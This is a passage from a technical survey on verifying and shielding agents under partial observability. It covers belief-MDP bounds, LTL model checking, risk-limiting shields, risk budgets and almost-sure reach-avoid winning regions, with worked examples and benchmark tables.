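Although the problem is undecidable for general models, a tool can still try to compute lower and upper bounds on the best probability. If both bounds fall on the same side of λ, they settle whether the formula holds, but this won't always happen.

Bork and colleagues' version of the model checker Storm starts at the initial belief and explores the beliefs that can follow. Where it stops, it uses a safe bound on the value of the unexplored beliefs. The value from the underlying MDP can serve as an upper bound, but Bork and colleagues found that this works poorly on its own, because the MDP value may be one almost everywhere and a belief can keep approaching a limit without reaching it.

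They therefore also replace beliefs with nearby points on a grid. For the problem of deciding correctly within two steps, suppose the only grid points are b(clear) = 0, 0.5 and 1, with values 1, 0.9 and 1. The belief 0.8 is a mixture of 0.5, with weight 0.4, and 1, with weight 0.6, so the estimate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.96, while the true value is 0.9. With grid points every 0.25, the estimate falls to 0.92. Convexity guarantees that such an estimate is never too low. Intuitively, replacing a belief with a random choice between its neighbours, and letting the agent know which one it got, gives the agent extra information.

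Lower bounds are simpler to find, since the success rate of any actual policy is a lower bound. Storm can also get one by exploring part of the belief MDP and counting every unexplored branch as a failure to reach the target. It then refines the grid and the exploration where the gap between the upper and lower bounds looks largest, until the bounds show whether the formula holds or Storm runs out of time or memory.

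| Benchmark | States | Observations | MDP value | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 17 | 4 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Refuel, small | 208 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Refuel, large | 470 | 66 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Drone, narrow view | 1,226 | 384 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Drone, wide view | 1,226 | 761 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

These are the best bounds that Bork and colleagues report for each case. PRISM, an older model checker that also uses a grid, could only place the first value between 0.21 and 1. The number of states does not reliably predict difficulty. The two drone models are equally large, but the gap between the bounds shrinks from 0.12 to 0.01 when the drone has more distinct observations and so less uncertainty. For the large Refuel model, memory ran out before the analysis could determine whether the target is reachable with probability 0.5.

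Another approach is to search directly for a finite-state controller, a policy with a fixed number of memory states. At the door, a controller could look until one kind of reading leads by n, then act on that reading. It needs 2n − 1 memory states to track the lead. It decides correctly with probability 0.9 with one memory state, 0.988 with three and 0.9986 with five. Each probability is guaranteed for that controller but doesn't limit how much better another policy might do.

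*Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (2022) automates such a search, and *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) confirms that the related tool PAYNT can return only lower bounds. Lower bounds are enough for synthesis, where the user needs only one good policy. They are not enough to verify safety against an opponent, because Bork and colleagues see little reason to assume that an opponent has a small memory. The right amount of memory is also hard to choose, because finding the minimum that a task needs is undecidable, as *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* points out. Belief exploration and controller search can help each other. *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (2024) takes the policy that Storm finds by exploring beliefs and learns a compact controller from it.

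### From formula to automaton

So far, the requirement has been to reach or avoid a set of states. Checking a longer LTL formula requires a record of what has already happened, which an automaton can keep, as in monitoring. In a product model, each state is a pair (s, q) of a hidden state s and an automaton state q. Satisfying the formula then means reaching certain pairs.

Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, build the product of the POMDP and an automaton for the formula. If the formula depends on hidden states, the agent may not know the automaton state either. A robot told to visit A and then B may be unsure whether it has been to A, so it needs a belief over pairs of POMDP and automaton states. The method looks for groups of pairs in which a run can stay forever while satisfying the formula,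 and gives a reward of one for reaching them. It then passes the problem to SARSOP, a point-based planner that computes alpha vectors only for a sample of beliefs that a good policy is likely to reach, and maintains upper and lower bounds on the value.

In one test, a drone had to reach the far corner of a grid without being detected by a ground agent, which the drone could see only from nearby. On a 5 × 5 grid, with 626 states, SARSOP took 96 seconds to show that the highest achievable probability of success was between 0.96 and 0.969. On a 7 × 7 grid, with 2,402 states, it reached its memory limit after three and a half hours, with bounds of 0.94 and 0.959. These bounds show that the drone can meet a requirement of 0.95 on the smaller grid, but not whether it can on the larger one. A problem in which a rover had to collect a good rock, avoid bad ones and leave was much easier, despite having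 more states. With 12,545 states, SARSOP took 87 seconds and left a gap of 0.0009 between the bounds. Bouton and colleagues explain that the drone problem is harder because the drone's belief spreads over many possible positions of the ground agent.

The simplest safety formula for the slippery 10 × 10 grid, "always not C", shows a problem with requirements that have no deadline. Every move can go wrong, so over infinite time the agent will eventually slip into C whatever it does, and the probability of satisfying the formula is zero unless the agent starts with some way out. Adding a deadline, or a place where the agent can stop safely, makes the requirement meaningful again.

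*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* identifies an error in how the method handles formulas about what happens forever. Bouton and colleagues look for the winning pairs in the underlying MDP, where the agent can see which pair it is in. As with the two rooms that look the same, each state may be winning on its own even though no single choice is right for both, and a belief divided between them still gets a reward of one. The upper bound from SARSOP is still valid, because overestimating the agent's chances can only raise it, but the lower bound may be wrong. In a small example from the paper, the method reported a success probability of 1 for a policy whose actual probability was 0. The drone's task doesn't have this problem, because once the drone reaches the corner undetected, the formula is satisfied whatever happens later.

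### Sound rewards for LTL

*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* rewards the agent only for what it can guarantee without knowing the state. It first finds winning supports, which are sets of states from which a single policy satisfies the formula with probability one, whichever state in the set is the true one. The reward at a belief is the largest probability that the belief assigns to any one winning support. For example, suppose a belief assigns probability 0.5 to a set from which action a wins, 0.4 to a state from which only action c wins, and 0.1 to a state from which no action wins. The reward is 0.5, not the combined 0.9, because the agent cannot take both actions at once.

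An agent that commits to the best winning support satisfies the formula with at least this probability. It may do better by waiting, however, because another observation could concentrate its belief. The planner weighs these options by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and spends most of its simulations on the actions that look best so far. Each simulation picks the action a with the largest value of

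V̂(ha) + c · √(log N(h) / N(ha))

where V̂(ha) is the average result so far of taking a after history h, N counts visits, and c is a constant. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, so it doesn't settle on one too early. In the small example, the search moves through several states to a belief that gives 0.8 to a winning state, and commits there.

The larger tests used 30,000 simulations for each decision. In one set, an agent on a grid had to avoid traps forever and either reach a goal once or return to it infinitely often. The probabilities were as follows.

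| Grid | Reach the goal once | Keep returning to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.689 | 0.726 |
| 50 × 50 | 0.334 | 0.530 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.272 | 0.308 |
| 120 × 120 | 0.000 | 0.058 |

Any run that keeps returning to the goal also reaches it once, so the best probabilities in the middle column must be at least as high as those in the last. The search found lower values in every row. On the 50 × 50 grid, its result for the easier task was therefore below the best possible probability by about 0.2 or more. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* attributes this to a larger automaton, which makes the product larger and the search deeper. Likewise, the 0.000 in the last row means only that the search found nothing, and the task may still be possible. The results are useful as lower bounds on what an agent can achieve, with some sampling error because the planner estimates the belief from simulated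 states. In the small example, its estimate started at 0.766 and ended at 0.797, against a true value of 0.8.

### When the formula is about the belief

The atoms of iLTL are inequalities on the belief, so the agent always knows which atoms hold and therefore knows the automaton state exactly. Each state of the product is a pair (b, q), where b is the belief and q is the automaton state.

Wang and colleagues proposed such a product for learning a policy that earns as much reward as possible while satisfying an iLTL constraint. Their method learns two functions, one for the expected reward and one for the highest probability of satisfying the constraint after each action. The agent is supposed to take only actions for which that probability is one, but during training it occasionally tries others, so the constraint doesn't protect it then. They report no experiments. The algorithm is meant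 for models with unknown probabilities, but it updates the belief with Bayes' rule, which requires those probabilities. It also treats a constraint as satisfied once the automaton enters an accepting state, although the acceptance condition requires infinitely many visits.

Wang and colleagues state that both functions are convex and piecewise linear, so that alpha vectors can represent them. Xuan and Wang later wrote that this assumption fails for objectives defined on beliefs, and the door example confirms this. Suppose the formula is "eventually b(clear) ≥ 0.95" and only one look is allowed. From b(clear) = 0.6, even a "clear" reading raises the belief only to 0.931, so the probability of success is 0. From 0.7, a "clear" reading raises it to 0.955, so the probability of success is the probability of that reading, 0.66. From 0.8, it is 0.74. The probability of success jumps at about 0.68,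 and its value at 0.7 is far above 0.37, the average of its values at 0.6 and 0.8, so the function is not convex. Wang and colleagues overlooked that the automaton's next state depends on the belief, through the atoms.

Storm's grid estimates rely on convexity too, so they no longer give an upper bound for belief predicates. For example, at a belief of 0.7, a grid with points at 0.6 and 0.8 would give an estimate of 0.37, below the true value of 0.66. Exploring the tree of beliefs still gives both bounds if one counts unexplored branches as successes for the upper bound and as failures for the lower bound.

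Xuan and Wang use Monte Carlo tree search, which doesn't depend on the shape of the value function. Because their formulas are co-safe, the task reduces to reaching an accepting state of a finite automaton. They tested this on the drone that searches for a moving target, on a 4 × 4 grid with 256 hidden states. The drone had to become more than 90% sure of the target's location and only then enter the landing zone in the far corner. The formula needs 256 inequalities for the first part of this task, but the automaton has only four states.

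With 2,000 simulations per decision, the drone succeeded in 87 of 100 runs, and the successful runs took 40.7 steps on average. Four of the 13 failures exceeded the 100-step limit, and Xuan and Wang attribute the others to the randomness of the search. Each simulation covered only 20 steps, about half the length of a typical successful run, so few simulations early in a run could have reached the landing zone. This short horizon may have caused some of the failures.

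Xuan and Wang prove that the search converges to the best policy as the number of simulations grows, if it looks far enough ahead. They show that a sufficient search depth exists for any desired precision but give no way to calculate it. The 87% is therefore an observed success rate for one setting of the planner, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 92%. It isn't an upper bound on the best achievable probability, so it can't show whether a better policy would have succeeded in the 13 failed runs.

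## How does a safety formula become a limit on actions?

Model checking shows whether a suitable policy exists. A shield must allow or block actions at each step, even though the agent's policy may be unknown or still changing. The formula P≤λ [eventually within n steps, U] concerns whole runs, so turning it into a rule for single actions requires an assumption about how the run will continue.

### Absolute and relative limits

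The usual assumption is that the agent will behave as safely as possible from the next step on. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, first apply it to an agent that sees its state. Let mₙ(s) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching U within n steps from state s, with mₙ(s) = 1 if s is already in U. The risk of taking action a in state s is then

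σ(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · mₙ(s′)

Under the absolute rule, the shield allows an action a if σ(s, a) ≤ λ. The recursion from the previous section gives mₙ, where n is the shield's lookahead, if it takes the minimum over actions instead of the maximum.

The test case is a small robot that stands in for an aircraft following the centreline of a taxiway. The model has five sideways positions and three headings. The aircraft can go straight, left or right. It takes the chosen action with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. It fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

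Suppose the aircraft is at the far left, facing straight ahead, and the lookahead is two steps. If it steers right, then with probability 0.05 it goes left by mistake and fails at once. With probability 0.9 it moves inwards, to a state whose least two-step risk is 0.0525. With probability 0.05 it carries straight on and stays at the far left, where the least two-step risk is 0.0975. The risk of steering right is therefore 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.0525 + 0.05 × 0.0975, or about 0.102.

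An older rule, the δ-shield, compares each action with the safest one available. As Heck and colleagues define it, it allows an action if δ times the action's risk is at most the lowest achievable risk in that state. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The table applies both rules to the taxiway model, for an aircraft facing straight ahead.

| Position | Risk of straight | Risk of left | Risk of right | Absolute rule, λ = 0.12 | Relative rule, δ = 0.5 |
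|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| centre | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0.053 | all three | straight |
| left | 0.017 | 0.134 | 0.055 | straight, right | straight |
| far left | 0.140 | 0.908 | 0.102 | right | straight, right |

The relative rule is stricter in the centre, where risks are low, and more lenient at the edge. It blocks a turn with a risk of 0.053 in the centre because going straight is even safer, but it allows an action with a risk of 0.140 at the far left because the best alternative is only slightly safer.

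If the aircraft is at the far left and pointing left, even its safest action has a risk of 0.188, so the absolute rule allows no action. The relative rule always allows the safest action, even if that action is certain to end in failure. This is why Scarbro and colleagues say that the relative rule gives no overall guarantee.

A relative limit also lets the danger grow gradually. Suppose the least achievable risk starts at 0.01 and doubles with each move, to 0.02, then 0.04, and so on. With δ = 0.5, the δ-shield allows every move, but after six moves the agent will fail with probability at least 0.64. An absolute limit of 0.05 would stop it at 0.04. For any δ and any risk limit strictly between zero and one, Heck and colleagues construct a model in which the δ-shield allows an action after which the agent can no longer keep to that risk limit. A relative limit can also be far too strict.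 If some action carries no risk, twice its risk is still zero, so the δ-shield blocks every action that carries any risk.

### From states to beliefs

An agent that cannot see its state can't look up the right row of such a table. Its shield has to map the history of actions and observations to a set of allowed actions, as the first section explained. Scarbro and Mangal build this map from a shield for visible states. Let Ω(s) be the set of actions that the state-based shield allows in state s. The probability that action a is allowed in the true state is

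φₐ(b) = Σ b(s), over all states s with a in Ω(s)

and the lifted shield allows a if φₐ(b) ≥ β. At the door, Ω(clear) contains all three actions and Ω(blocked) contains only looking and stopping. So φ for going is b(clear), and the result is the shield from the first section.

The method works with any state-based shield. Scarbro and Mangal mostly start from a set of states in which the agent can remain for N steps with at least a given probability, and Ω(s) contains the actions likely enough to keep it there. They lift a state-based shield to beliefs because computing a shield directly over beliefs scales poorly, particularly in their setting, where the sensor's error rates are also uncertain.

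The lift counts the states in which an action passes, but not how risky the action is in each. Suppose the aircraft faces straight ahead and believes that it is in the centre with probability 0.7 and at the far left with probability 0.3. Under the absolute rule from the table, steering right passes in both positions, so its φ is 1. Going straight passes only in the centre, so its φ is 0.7. At β = 0.95 the shield therefore blocks going straight and allows only steering right, even though going straight has an average risk of 0.049 and steering right has a higher one of 0.7 × 0.053 + 0.3 × 0.102, or 0.067.

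The two tolerances also add up. An allowed action may have a risk of up to λ in the states where it passes and up to 1 in the others, so its average risk can be as high as 1 − β(1 − λ). With β = 0.95 and λ = 0.05, this bound is 0.0975, nearly twice either tolerance.

Even this figure assumes that the agent will see its state after acting, because mₙ covers policies that see it. For example, the two rooms that look the same but have their exits on opposite sides could each have a drop on the wrong side. An action that puts the agent in one of them at random would then have σ = 0 and pass at any β, but the agent would fall with probability 0.5 if it had to choose a side. To avoid this error, one has to find the least achievable risk on the belief MDP, which takes far more computation.

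### How allowed risks add up

A limit on each action does not put the same limit on the run. For an agent that sees its state, Scarbro and colleagues prove that under the absolute rule the probability of reaching U within N steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ᴺ

The bound holds if the shield allows at least one action in the initial state and the agent never gets stuck. The shield allows only actions whose risk σ(s, a) is at most λ. This risk includes the chance that the action leads straight into U, so that chance is also at most λ. An agent that is still safe therefore stays safe for one more step with probability at least 1 − λ, and for N steps with probability at least (1 − λ)ᴺ. The probability of reaching U within N steps is then at most 1 − (1 − λ)ᴺ. With λ = 0.05, this limit is 0.40 for 10 steps, 0.64 for 20 and 0.994 for 100.

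The bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose the agent can always choose between an action that never fails and one that fails with probability λ. If it takes the risky action every time, its total risk equals the bound. The example also shows why the lookahead n does not appear in the bound. The shield calculates σ as if the agent will act safely from the next step on, so the risky action has σ = λ and is allowed for any n. In other systems, a longer lookahead can make the agent safer than the bound requires.

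The assumption that the agent never gets stuck is harder to meet. An agent can get stuck because its shield does not look far enough ahead. If a car needs five steps to brake before a cliff and the shield looks only three steps ahead, the shield allows full speed until no action is acceptable. Looking further ahead does not always help, since an allowed action may have a small chance of leading to a state from which failure is certain but not immediate. Scarbro and colleagues describe a model in which a shielded agent gets stuck with a probability as close to one as desired. They suggest treating a stuck state as a signal to abort or hand over to a person. This is reasonable for a taxiing aircraft, which can stop, but less so for one in the air.

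The paper proves the bound only for agents that see their state and leaves a similar guarantee for imperfect perception to future work. The simple argument seems to carry over to beliefs, although this is an inference and not a result from the paper. If the model is correct and each allowed action leads to a crash with probability at most λ, given the agent's history and no crash so far, then the same product bounds the risk of the run.

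The total risk can be large even when every step meets the limit. Suppose an agent faces twenty independent doors. It looks once at each door, goes through if the reading is "clear", and otherwise skips it. Before the agent looks, the crash risk at each door is 0.02. Whenever it goes through, its belief that the door is blocked is 0.027, so every step meets a limit of 0.05. The probability of at least one crash over the twenty doors is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 0.33. Counting each door as one step, the general bound is 0.64.

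To keep the total risk below 0.05 with the same cap at every door, the cap has to be 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or 0.0026. An agent with two more "clear" readings than "blocked" ones assigns probability 0.0031 to the door being blocked, so it has to keep looking until the lead is three. This cap is stricter than necessary. Suppose the agent instead acts as soon as either kind of reading leads by two. It goes through 79% of the doors, with a risk of 0.0024 per door and 0.048 in total. This policy meets the limit for the whole trip, but the cap forbids it from going through any door.

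### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

Ideally, a shield would keep every agent's total risk within the limit and never interfere with an agent whose policy already meets it. When the limit is zero and the agent sees its state, a shield can do both by allowing exactly the actions after which zero risk is still achievable. Heck and colleagues prove that, for every limit strictly between zero and one, there is a model for which no shield can do both.

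In the paper's counterexample, the agent has a 0.5 probability of ending up in each of two places. In each place, it can choose between a safe action and one that is certain to end in disaster. If the risk limit is 0.5, a policy that takes the disastrous action in either place but not both is acceptable, because its total risk is exactly 0.5. A policy that takes it in both places has a risk of 1, which exceeds the limit.

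Suppose the agent is in the first place and proposes the disastrous action. Whether its policy is acceptable depends on what it would have done in the second place, but the shield has no record of that because the agent did not go there. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an acceptable policy. If it allows the action, it has to block the disastrous action in the second place, which interferes with the other acceptable policy. Adding a random step at the start adapts the example to limits other than 0.5.

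Heck and colleagues treat only fully observable models, but we can infer that their theorem also covers partial observability, because an MDP is a POMDP whose observations reveal the state. The single-door example also shows the conflict. Suppose the agent looks once and the risk limit is 0.19. Going only after a "clear" reading has a total risk of 0.02, and going only after a "blocked" reading has a risk of 0.18. Both policies meet the limit, but an agent that goes after either reading crashes with probability 0.2. A shield that guarantees the limit must therefore interfere with at least one of the two acceptable policies. The choice is easy here because nobody needs an agent that goes only after a "blocked" reading, but the theorem does not distinguish between useful and useless policies.

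### Shields that give up part of the guarantee

One way round the theorem is to make an assumption about the branches that the agent did not take. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues counts those branches as if the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It keeps a running total of the extra risk along the actual path:

Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · (σ(sₖ, aₖ) − m(sₖ))

Here Pr(hₖ) is the probability of the path up to step k under the agent's choices, and m is the lowest risk achievable with no deadline. Once another risky action would take the total above λ − m(s₀), the shield allows only the safest actions.

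For example, suppose an agent has two consecutive chances to take a shortcut with a crash risk of 0.1, followed by a stretch with an unavoidable risk of 0.1. The limit is 0.2, so the shortcuts can add at most 0.1 to the total risk. The first adds 0.09, raising the risk from 0.1 to 0.19. The second would add another 0.9 × 0.09, or 0.081, so the shield blocks it. The absolute rule with λ = 0.2 allows both shortcuts, because each has a σ of only 0.19, and the total risk is then 0.271.

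The optimistic shield never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it does not guarantee the limit. In the two-place example it allows the disastrous action in both places, because each path on its own uses up exactly 0.5. The pessimistic shield is based on the opposite assumption, that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It guarantees the limit but blocks the disastrous action in both places.

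What Heck and colleagues call saturated shields lie between the two. They guarantee the limit, but allowing any further policy would break it. In the two-place example, for any p between 0 and 1, there is a saturated shield that lets the agent take the disastrous action with probability at most p at the first place and at most 1 − p at the second. Each p gives a different shield, and none is more permissive than another.

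No general algorithm for computing a saturated shield is known, but one method approaches it gradually. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of the agent's past choices. For each logged choice, it computes how dangerous the worst policy would be if the shield allowed that choice too, and adds the choice if the risk stays within the limit. The order matters, because adding an unimportant choice early can leave too little of the risk limit for a more important one later. An online version does the same while the agent operates, but updates the shield only between runs. Updating it during a run would bring back the original problem. In the two-place example, each run would add the disastrous action for whichever place the agent was in.

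Heck and colleagues compared these shields on four models, with three kinds of agent and three risk limits for each model. These are some of the results for agents trained to maximise reward without regard to safety. The share of allowed actions covers the first 50 steps of a run.

| Model and risk limit | Risk without a shield | Safest actions only: share allowed | Relative rule with a fixed margin: risk, share allowed | Built from a log: risk, share allowed |
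|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.050, 85% |
| Drone delivery, 0.2 | 0.240 | 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 66% |
| Larger drone delivery, 0.2 | 0.912 | 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% |

The relative rule in this table adds a fixed margin to the lowest risk instead of multiplying it. It often blocked either almost every risky action or none, although in the last row it stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the shield built from a log. Users cannot tell in advance which of these will happen.

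With the optimistic shield and a limit of 0.05, an agent that acted at random in the corridor still ended up in the pit with probability 0.731, almost the same as without a shield. This is probably because random choices spread the risk over very many paths, each so improbable that its own total risk stays small.

Random behaviour is also hard for shields built from logs, because a random agent seldom repeats a history in the log. For the random agent in the smaller drone task, the log-based shield allowed 72% of actions at every limit, no more than the shield that permits only the safest actions. A version that used only the current state allowed 81% at a limit of 0.2. With other agents, that version was often much stricter. Learning from histories could be even harder under partial observability, because the same hidden situation can follow many different sequences of readings.

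### Carrying a risk budget

A shield can avoid guessing about the other branches if the agent declares in advance how much risk it wants to take in each. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach a number q to each state, the highest probability of failure that the agent may still incur. At the start, q equals the risk limit λ. With each action, the agent also chooses a new level q′(s′) for every state s′ that could follow. The shield accepts the choice if

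Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · q′(s′) ≤ q, and q′(s′) ≥ m(s′) for every s′

The first condition prevents the agent from allocating more risk than it has, and the second prevents it from promising a lower risk than any policy can achieve. If the agent chooses its action at random, the first condition applies to the average over actions.

In the two-place example, the agent starts with q = 0.5. It can assign a level of 1 to one place and 0 to the other, which allows the disastrous action only in the place with level 1. It can also assign 0.5 to both and take the disastrous action with probability 0.5 in each, but it cannot assign 1 to both. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because this shield receives information that an ordinary shield doesn't.

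The paper proves that, when the values m are exact, every policy the shield accepts stays within the risk limit, and the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best safe policy without it. In practice the values are approximations, and they must not be too low. Ordinary value iteration approaches m from below, so the agent could promise levels that it cannot keep. The paper therefore uses a method that also computes an upper bound. With a suitable upper bound, the agent always has an acceptable choice, unlike under the absolute rule.

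The shielded agents stayed within limits of 0.001 to 0.05 throughout training in six test environments, the largest a Pacman maze with over 100,000 states. They learned only slightly more slowly than agents without a shield, except in a bridge-crossing task, where the shortest route was too dangerous and they first had to find another one.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, keep the budget but replace the known model with a learned estimate of future cost. The guarantee then concerns the expected cost, and during training the bound on it depends on how accurate the estimate is. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, extend the budget to a fragment of PCTL with nested operators, using a separate counter for each temporal formula inside a P. One of their test formulas is

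P≥0.9 [always P≥0.6 [always not unsafe]]

The formula requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the agent never enters a state from which its chance of staying safe forever is below 0.6. A designer might want a person to take over in such a state.

All three methods assume an agent that sees its state. Using beliefs as the states would be a natural extension, but the papers do not do this, so what follows is an inference. Suppose the agent arrives at the first of the twenty doors with q = 0.05 and looks. It can assign a level of 0 to the "blocked" reading and 0.05 / 0.74 = 0.068 to the "clear" reading. Going through after "clear" carries a risk of 0.027, which leaves a level of 0.042 for the remaining doors if the agent gets through. After a "blocked" reading, however, it may take no risk at any later door. The policy that waits for a lead of two readings also stays within the limit of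 0.05, because its total risk is 0.048 and the agent can set each level to the policy's remaining risk. Under the equal cap for each door, the same policy could not go through any of them.

The least achievable risk m is harder to compute for beliefs than for states, and without a deadline no algorithm can compute it in general. But the shield needs only a suitable upper bound on m, and the risk of any fixed fallback policy is one. At the doors, the fallback is to stop, which has zero risk. A robot that can't stop safely would need a fallback whose risk its designers can bound from every belief the robot might reach. If that bound is loose, the shield will block actions that are safe enough.

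## When is it enough to know which states are possible?

The shields in the previous section compare risks, so they need the model's probabilities. Most of these probabilities are unnecessary when a requirement allows no risk. Suppose a designer names a set of avoid states and a set of goal states. A policy wins if it enters an avoid state with probability zero and reaches a goal state with probability one. In PCTL, the two conditions are P≤0 [eventually avoid] and P≥1 [eventually goal]. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) calls this an almost-sure reach-avoid specification. "Almost-sure" allows exceptions that have probability zero. For example, a robot that opens a jammed door with probability 0.5 at each attempt gets through almost surely, although it could conceivably fail forever.

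### Why the probabilities drop out

For a fixed policy and initial belief b, the risk is the average of Pr(avoid | s) over the states, weighted by b(s), as with any PCTL formula at a belief. Since probabilities are never negative, the risk is zero only if Pr(avoid | s) is zero for every state with b(s) above zero, however small b(s) is. Similarly, since probabilities never exceed one, the probability of reaching the goal is one only if it is one from each of those states. A policy that wins from one belief therefore wins from every belief with the same support.

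The exact transition and observation probabilities don't matter either. A policy enters an avoid state with probability zero exactly when no finite sequence of possible steps leads there. For the goal, suppose the agent chooses its actions based only on the support, and from every situation it can get into, some possible sequence of at most n steps leads to the goal. There are finitely many combinations of state and support, so these sequences have a smallest probability p, which is above zero. The probability that the agent hasn't reached the goal after kn steps is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows. With a smaller p, the agent may take longer to reach the goal, but the limit is still zero.

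A designer therefore needs only a list of the possible transitions and observations. If the list is exactly right, Carr and colleagues show that a shield computed with made-up probabilities also protects the real system. If the requirement only forbids avoid states, the list may include transitions that never happen, which just makes the shield more cautious. If the agent must also reach a goal, extra transitions can be a problem, because the only route to the goal might go through a door that opens in the model but is welded shut in reality. A missing transition is worse, because the agent may then be in a state that its support leaves out.

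The argument does not extend to every LTL formula. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with two states, which can be pictured as a machine that eventually breaks permanently without any signal. After the first step, the support is always {working, broken}, even though the belief in "working" shrinks towards zero. The requirement "always eventually working" fails almost surely, but it appears to hold if a support counts as "working" whenever at least one of its states does. Requiring all of the support's states to be "working" instead leads to errors in other models. Supports are more reliable when the agent repeatedly learns its exact state, because a support with one state contains as much information as the belief.

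### The winning region of a small maze

A support is winning if some policy satisfies the requirement from it, and a winning region is a set of winning supports. The shield allows an action only if every support that could follow lies in the region. After each action and observation, the agent updates the support to the states that the action could have led to and that could have produced the observation.

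Junges and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze:

```
1   2   3   4   5
6       7       8
9      10      11
```

Cell 10 is the goal, and cells 9 and 11 are avoid states. The run ends when the agent reaches any of these. The agent sees only which directions are open, so cells 2 and 4 look the same, and so do cells 6, 7 and 8. There are 13 possible supports before the run ends: {1}, {3}, {5}, the three non-empty subsets of {2, 4} and the seven of {6, 7, 8}. We assume each move either succeeds or leaves the agent where it is.

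The largest winning region can be found by elimination:

1. List all supports that contain no avoid state.
2. For each support, keep only the actions after which every possible next support is still on the list. Delete supports with no actions left.
3. Delete any support that contains a state from which the remaining actions offer no route to the goal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

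In the maze, if the support contains cell 6 or 8, going south could lead to an avoid state, so step 2 removes that action. The agent can still go north, and every cell still has a route to the goal, so all 13 supports are winning. The right-hand column shows a variant in which the agent can't move back up from cells 6, 7 and 8.

| Support | Allowed in the original maze | Allowed with no way back up |
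|---|---|---|
| {1} | east, south | east |
| {5} | west, south | west |
| {3} | east, west, south | east, west, south |
| {2}, {4} or {2, 4} | east, west | east, west |
| {7} | north, south | south |
| any support with cell 6 or 8 | north | losing |

In the variant, the first pass deletes the six supports that contain cell 6 or 8, because their only action is south. The second pass blocks going south from cells 1 and 5, although neither move enters an avoid state directly. The support {6, 7} is losing even though {7} is winning.

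The support also gives the agent the memory it needs. An agent that starts in cell 6 or 8 must go north, but must go south when it later reaches cell 7, which looks the same.

Step 3 has to check each state in a support, not just the support as a whole. Suppose an agent is waiting for one of two identical lifts and can't tell which. One arrives with probability 0.5 at each step, and the other is broken. The support {working lift, broken lift} is losing because the agent can't reach the goal if its lift is the broken one. Checking only the graph of supports would make waiting long enough look certain to succeed, because "arrived" can follow this support and so the graph contains a path to the goal.

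This kind of shield doesn't make the agent move towards the goal, so in the maze the agent could walk between cells 1 and 2 forever. Junges and colleagues prove that the agent reaches the goal almost surely if it is fair, meaning that it keeps trying every allowed action in any support that keeps recurring. Choosing at random among the allowed actions is enough to make the agent fair. If the requirement has only avoid states, step 3 and the fairness condition are unnecessary.

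### Searching the supports

The number of supports grows exponentially because different states can produce the same observation, so it depends more on how many states look alike than on how many there are in total. In Junges and colleagues' tests, one maze of traps with 65 states and four observations has 2.9 × 10¹⁷ supports, while a pursuit task with 4,232 states and 2,202 observations has only 1.1 × 10⁸.

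They compared two ways of searching. The first stores the graph of supports as a decision diagram, a compressed form of a large table, and analyses it with Storm. The second uses a constraint solver, without ever building the graph, to find a policy that has one fixed response to each observation and wins from some set of states. In the maze, one such policy goes from cells 1 and 5 towards the middle, picks east or west at random in cells 2 and 4, and goes south in cells 3 and 7. In the next round, the solver may use any support from which this policy wins as a shortcut to the goal. It finds that an agent with support {6, 8} can go north and take the shortcut. The search continues until it finds no new winning supports.

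Every subset of a winning support is also winning, because a policy that works for all the states in the support works for any of them. The program therefore stores only the winning supports that are not contained in a larger one it has found.

| Task | States | Supports | Winning supports found | Time with solver | Time with decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, 4 × 4 | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 s | 400 s |
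| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 2 s | 6 s |
| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 30 s | out of memory |
| Evade, 6 × 6 | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 142 s | over 15 min |
| Avoid, 7 × 7 | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 s | over 15 min |

The solver finished all twelve test cases within 15 minutes, and the decision diagrams finished three. Because the solver looks for simple policies, it can miss part of the largest region. The resulting shield is still safe but may block more than necessary. Junges and colleagues report no such losses in their tests, although they could compare the solver with the exhaustive method only in the three cases that method finished.

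### Shields for learning agents

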